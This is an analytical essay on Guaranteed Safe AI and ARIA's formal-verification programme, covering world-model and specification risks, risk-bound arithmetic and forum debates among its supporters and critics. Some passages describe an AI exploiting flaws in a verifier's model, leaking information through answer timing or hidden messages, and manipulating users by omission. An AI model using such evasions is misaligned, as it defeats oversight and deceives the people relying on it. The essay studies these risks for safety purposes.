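These are the main threats to the full goal, starting with the most serious. The order is a judgement too.

1. The world model or the specification is wrong. A serious flaw in either can invalidate the guarantee, and nobody has written an adequate version of either for a general AI system.
2. Researchers discover the flaws too late, because some of them would appear only after deployment.
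3. Programs stop at the narrow goal. None of the four has published a series of steps from there to the full goal, and ARIA's changes moved its programme further away.
4. Time, money or political support runs out. Frontier AI may advance faster than the guarantees, and ARIA's funding ends in 2027.
5. The proofs are too hard to find. This was once a leading obstacle, but AI systems have become much better at proof in the past two years.

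Ample money and a leader with a perfect record would raise every proposal's funding and leadership ratings to high, but the lowest rating for every full goal would still be low. A perfect AI prover would not change that either, because well-posedness and feedback would stay low. Giving feedback more weight than well-posedness would swap the first two threats. This would make little practical difference, because the main harm of slow feedback is that it leaves errors in the model and the specification undiscovered.

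Milestones are another weak point. They are where the current narrow goals most often rate low, though this rating is probably also the easiest to raise. Dalrymple's plan from before he joined ARIA had the same problem. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a review of that plan by Charbel and Gabin, called the lack of prototypes concerning and suggested a small demonstration in a video game such as Super Mario. A reader of the review still gave Dalrymple credit for relying on specific technical ideas that others could test.

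Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic who called formal verification overrated, has complained that supporters use closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that they are important. He was commenting on Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and he also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The ratings support his complaint, since the evidence of feasibility comes from the programs' narrow goals, while much of the claimed importance comes from the full goal. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair because the framework was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that would test it. That was a reasonable answer then, but ARIA has since cancelled the physical demonstrations.

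In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Dalrymple put the chance of his earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, working in time at about 30 per cent. He later added a note to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* saying that ARIA's programme thesis had largely replaced that draft, so his estimate is not a forecast for the current programme.

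### Why a better prover doesn't lower the risk much

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system has at most a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm if the world model and the specification are right. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that either is wrong. The proof offers no protection in that case, and harm could then be certain, so the developers can claim only that the total risk is at most 5 + 0.01 = 5.01 per cent.

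| Improvement | Bound on the risk of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 5.01% |
| A proof that harm is impossible within the model | 5% |
| A 1% chance that the model or specification is wrong | 1.01% |
| A monitor that catches nine in ten such errors before they cause harm | 0.51% |

Even a perfect proof removes only 0.01 percentage points. Better models and better monitoring help far more.

The 5.01 per cent is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower because many errors are harmless. But claiming a lower figure requires an estimate of how often errors lead to harm, and that estimate needs its own evidence, as does the 5 per cent. Errors may also be more dangerous than usual when a capable AI system searches for plans that the verifier will accept, because it may find the ones that exploit a flaw in the model.

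Errors can also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate the assurance over n steps as (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of error per step. Over 10,000 steps, an ε of 10⁻⁴ leaves only 37 per cent assurance, while an ε of 10⁻⁶ leaves 99 per cent.

A controller that makes one decision a minute reaches 10,000 steps in a week. Keeping 99 per cent assurance for a year would require an ε of about one in 50 million, or roughly one error a century. Nobody could confirm that rate by watching a single system, though records from many similar systems would help.

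The two calculations describe different kinds of error. The formula covers new errors that may arise at each step. With an ε of 10⁻⁴, cutting the run from 10,000 steps to 1,000 raises the assurance from 37 to 90 per cent. But a shorter run doesn't correct a mistake that was in the model from the start, such as an unnoticed second inlet to the water tank.

The specification is no easier to get right. Developers could try to learn it from the choices people make, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most such data can't identify people's preferences uniquely, even in unlimited quantities. For example, somebody who always takes the bus may dislike driving, be unable to afford a car, or care about emissions. These explanations fit the same data but imply different responses to the offer of a free electric car. Developers could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to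 be harmful. The verifier would then need to reliably extract beliefs from a neural network, which is also an unsolved problem.

### People are the hardest part of the model

A world model has to include people whenever a system's effects depend on what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour both highly accurate and understandable. They add that such a model would amount to a general AI system.

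Their alternative treats people's behaviour as Knightian uncertainty instead of predicting it, so the guarantee must hold for every behaviour in a set. In the most cautious version, the set contains everything a person could physically do.

This can work well for a robot that stops near people. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop, and nobody nearby moves faster than 2 metres per second. While the robot is stopping, the gap between it and a person can shrink by at most (1 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.5 metres. If it brakes whenever somebody comes within 2 metres, it will stop before that person can touch it, whether they are walking, falling or trying to get hit. The proof requires working sensors and a limit on human speed, but no model of human psychology. The driving formula in RSS uses similar limits.

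The method fails when the system's output is a message. Suppose an AI assistant is about to tell somebody, "Your train leaves at nine," and the specification is that no message may lead to an injury. The person might react by rushing out of the house and running somebody over. If the set contains every possible reaction, the verifier must reject the message. It would have to reject a recipe or a weather forecast for the same reason.

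ARIA's sample specification, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, doesn't solve this. If people might do anything, they might behave safely without the message and dangerously with it. To allow a message giving the train time but block one that persuades somebody to hand over their savings, the model has to rule out some reactions or treat them as unlikely. That requires a theory of how words affect people, which the method was supposed to avoid.

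Physical help can cause a similar conflict. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" includes the example of a household robot that brings people things. If the robot has to stop 2 metres away from a person, it can't hand them a cup of tea. A rule that lets it come closer has to require slower movements or assume more about what the person will do.

Posting as davidad, Dalrymple said the most likely way for his approach to fail was paralysis, in which the AI system is so cautious that it does nothing. He thought some valuable tasks would avoid this, such as installing solar panels with robots that don't harm animals and speak to people only from a highly structured script. The script matters because engineers can examine a short list of sentences in advance, which they can't do for open conversation.

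Wei Dai, another forum participant, raised a related problem with the earlier plan. An AI system that does anything useful will affect people's later decisions in many small ways. The verifier must permit these effects but forbid propaganda, and Dai could not see how uncertainty about human behaviour could be used to distinguish the two.

### Can anyone put safe limits on human psychology?

In the discussion of Ammann's essay, one participant who generally likes formal verification doubted that it could deal with AI systems able to exploit human psychology. The participant asked how anyone would construct a "sound overapproximation" of human psychology, meaning a set of possible reactions that is certain to include the real one but is small enough for the verifier to accept useful outputs. The participant thought people could avoid the problem by not building such systems, or by using them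 only for tasks whose answer people can prove to be correct and unique. If supporters meant to limit the tasks, the participant asked how much economically valuable work would be left.

Another participant answered by proposing a limit on information, based on a specification Ammann had sketched. If a question has exactly one correct answer and a verifier checks it, the AI system can only give that answer or decline, a yes-or-no choice that conveys one bit of information. If no message of fewer than N bits can manipulate a person, and people stop using the system before its responses total N bits, they are safe from manipulation.

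The same participant listed several gaps in this idea. The system could convey extra information through the timing of its answers. Drugs and disease also affect people's minds, so the physical environment would need its own proofs. A thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand bits over a year. Above all, nobody knows a safe value for N.

The limit is useful for some questions in mathematics and software, but most practical tasks have many acceptable answers. If 1,024 designs for a machine all meet the specification, the choice among them conveys 10 bits, as much as 10 yes-or-no answers. A message of 20 words, each chosen freely from a list of 1,000, conveys about 200 bits. The number of bits is also a poor measure of the effect on people, since a system needs only one bit to withhold a correct flood warning.

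Dalrymple would restrict what highly capable AI systems do instead of modelling how people react to them. He suggested that these systems should influence people's minds only through results that people have agreed on in advance. General-purpose chatbots that capable would have to wait until researchers can reliably give AI human values, but he thought the economy could grow enormously without them. Joe Collman objected that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly, for example by leaving out information. Dalrymple hoped that penalising needless complexity would make hidden messages unlikely. Collman replied that such penalties could also remove helpful behaviour that nobody had thought to ask for.

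On balance, the critics have the better argument about conversation. Nobody in these exchanges offered a set of human reactions that would allow ordinary advice but exclude manipulation. The defenders would keep the most capable systems out of open conversation, which is coherent but gives up one of the main uses of general AI, so it doesn't achieve the full goal.

### The defenders' best case

Supporters point out that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. In the example above, developers who relied on testing would still face the 5 per cent chance of error, and might never estimate it. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models where they exist, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one for a general AI system.

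Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument has some merit, because a system that succeeds at such plans must predict their effects well. However, the system only has to predict the results of the plans it chooses, while a verifier needs a valid bound for every output it might approve. The system's knowledge could also be stored in a neural network that people cannot inspect.

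A world model doesn't need to cover everything, though. In a forum discussion of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic argued that caution helps little if the model can't make the relevant distinctions. For example, a model that can't tell secure code from code with an undiscovered flaw would have to block both. A defender replied that the model only has to predict what the specification mentions, just as cryptographers can prove a protocol secure without modelling its users. The critic countered that those few things might depend on almost anything else.

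Both can be right, depending on the specification. Proving that an AI system never communicates outside an approved channel may need only a modest model of its computer and network, but proving that nobody is harmed by what it sends through that channel requires a model of the people who receive it.

AI could also help write the models and specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could criticise a draft specification or find cases in which two drafts disagree. Ammann expects AI assistants to propose parts of a world model and reveal gaps in it by producing surprising consequences, much as they already help programmers. She doesn't want to automate the work completely, because the AI could introduce mistakes or deliberately sabotage the model. Human review could therefore remain a bottleneck. Andrew Dickson, whose objections Ammann was answering, added that if the work required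 a superintelligent AI, the help would come too late.

These ratings are most likely to improve through AI assistance. If it let engineers build and check a world model of a power grid within months, ARIA's original goal would look much more realistic. But AI progress in mathematics is only indirect evidence that this will happen, because an AI system can have a proof checked within seconds, while an error in a model of human behaviour may take years to show up.

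The strongest part of the defence is that narrow guarantees are valuable even if the full goal is out of reach. Verified software would remove many of the flaws that hackers and AI agents exploit. Rival companies or governments could use proofs to check that each other's systems meet an agreed rule, without having to trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect costs to fall, because once a specification and its tools exist, checking another system against them should be much cheaper than starting again. Verified software offers much less protection against a chatbot that manipulates its users, because a chatbot can do that while every line of the software it runs on works as specified.
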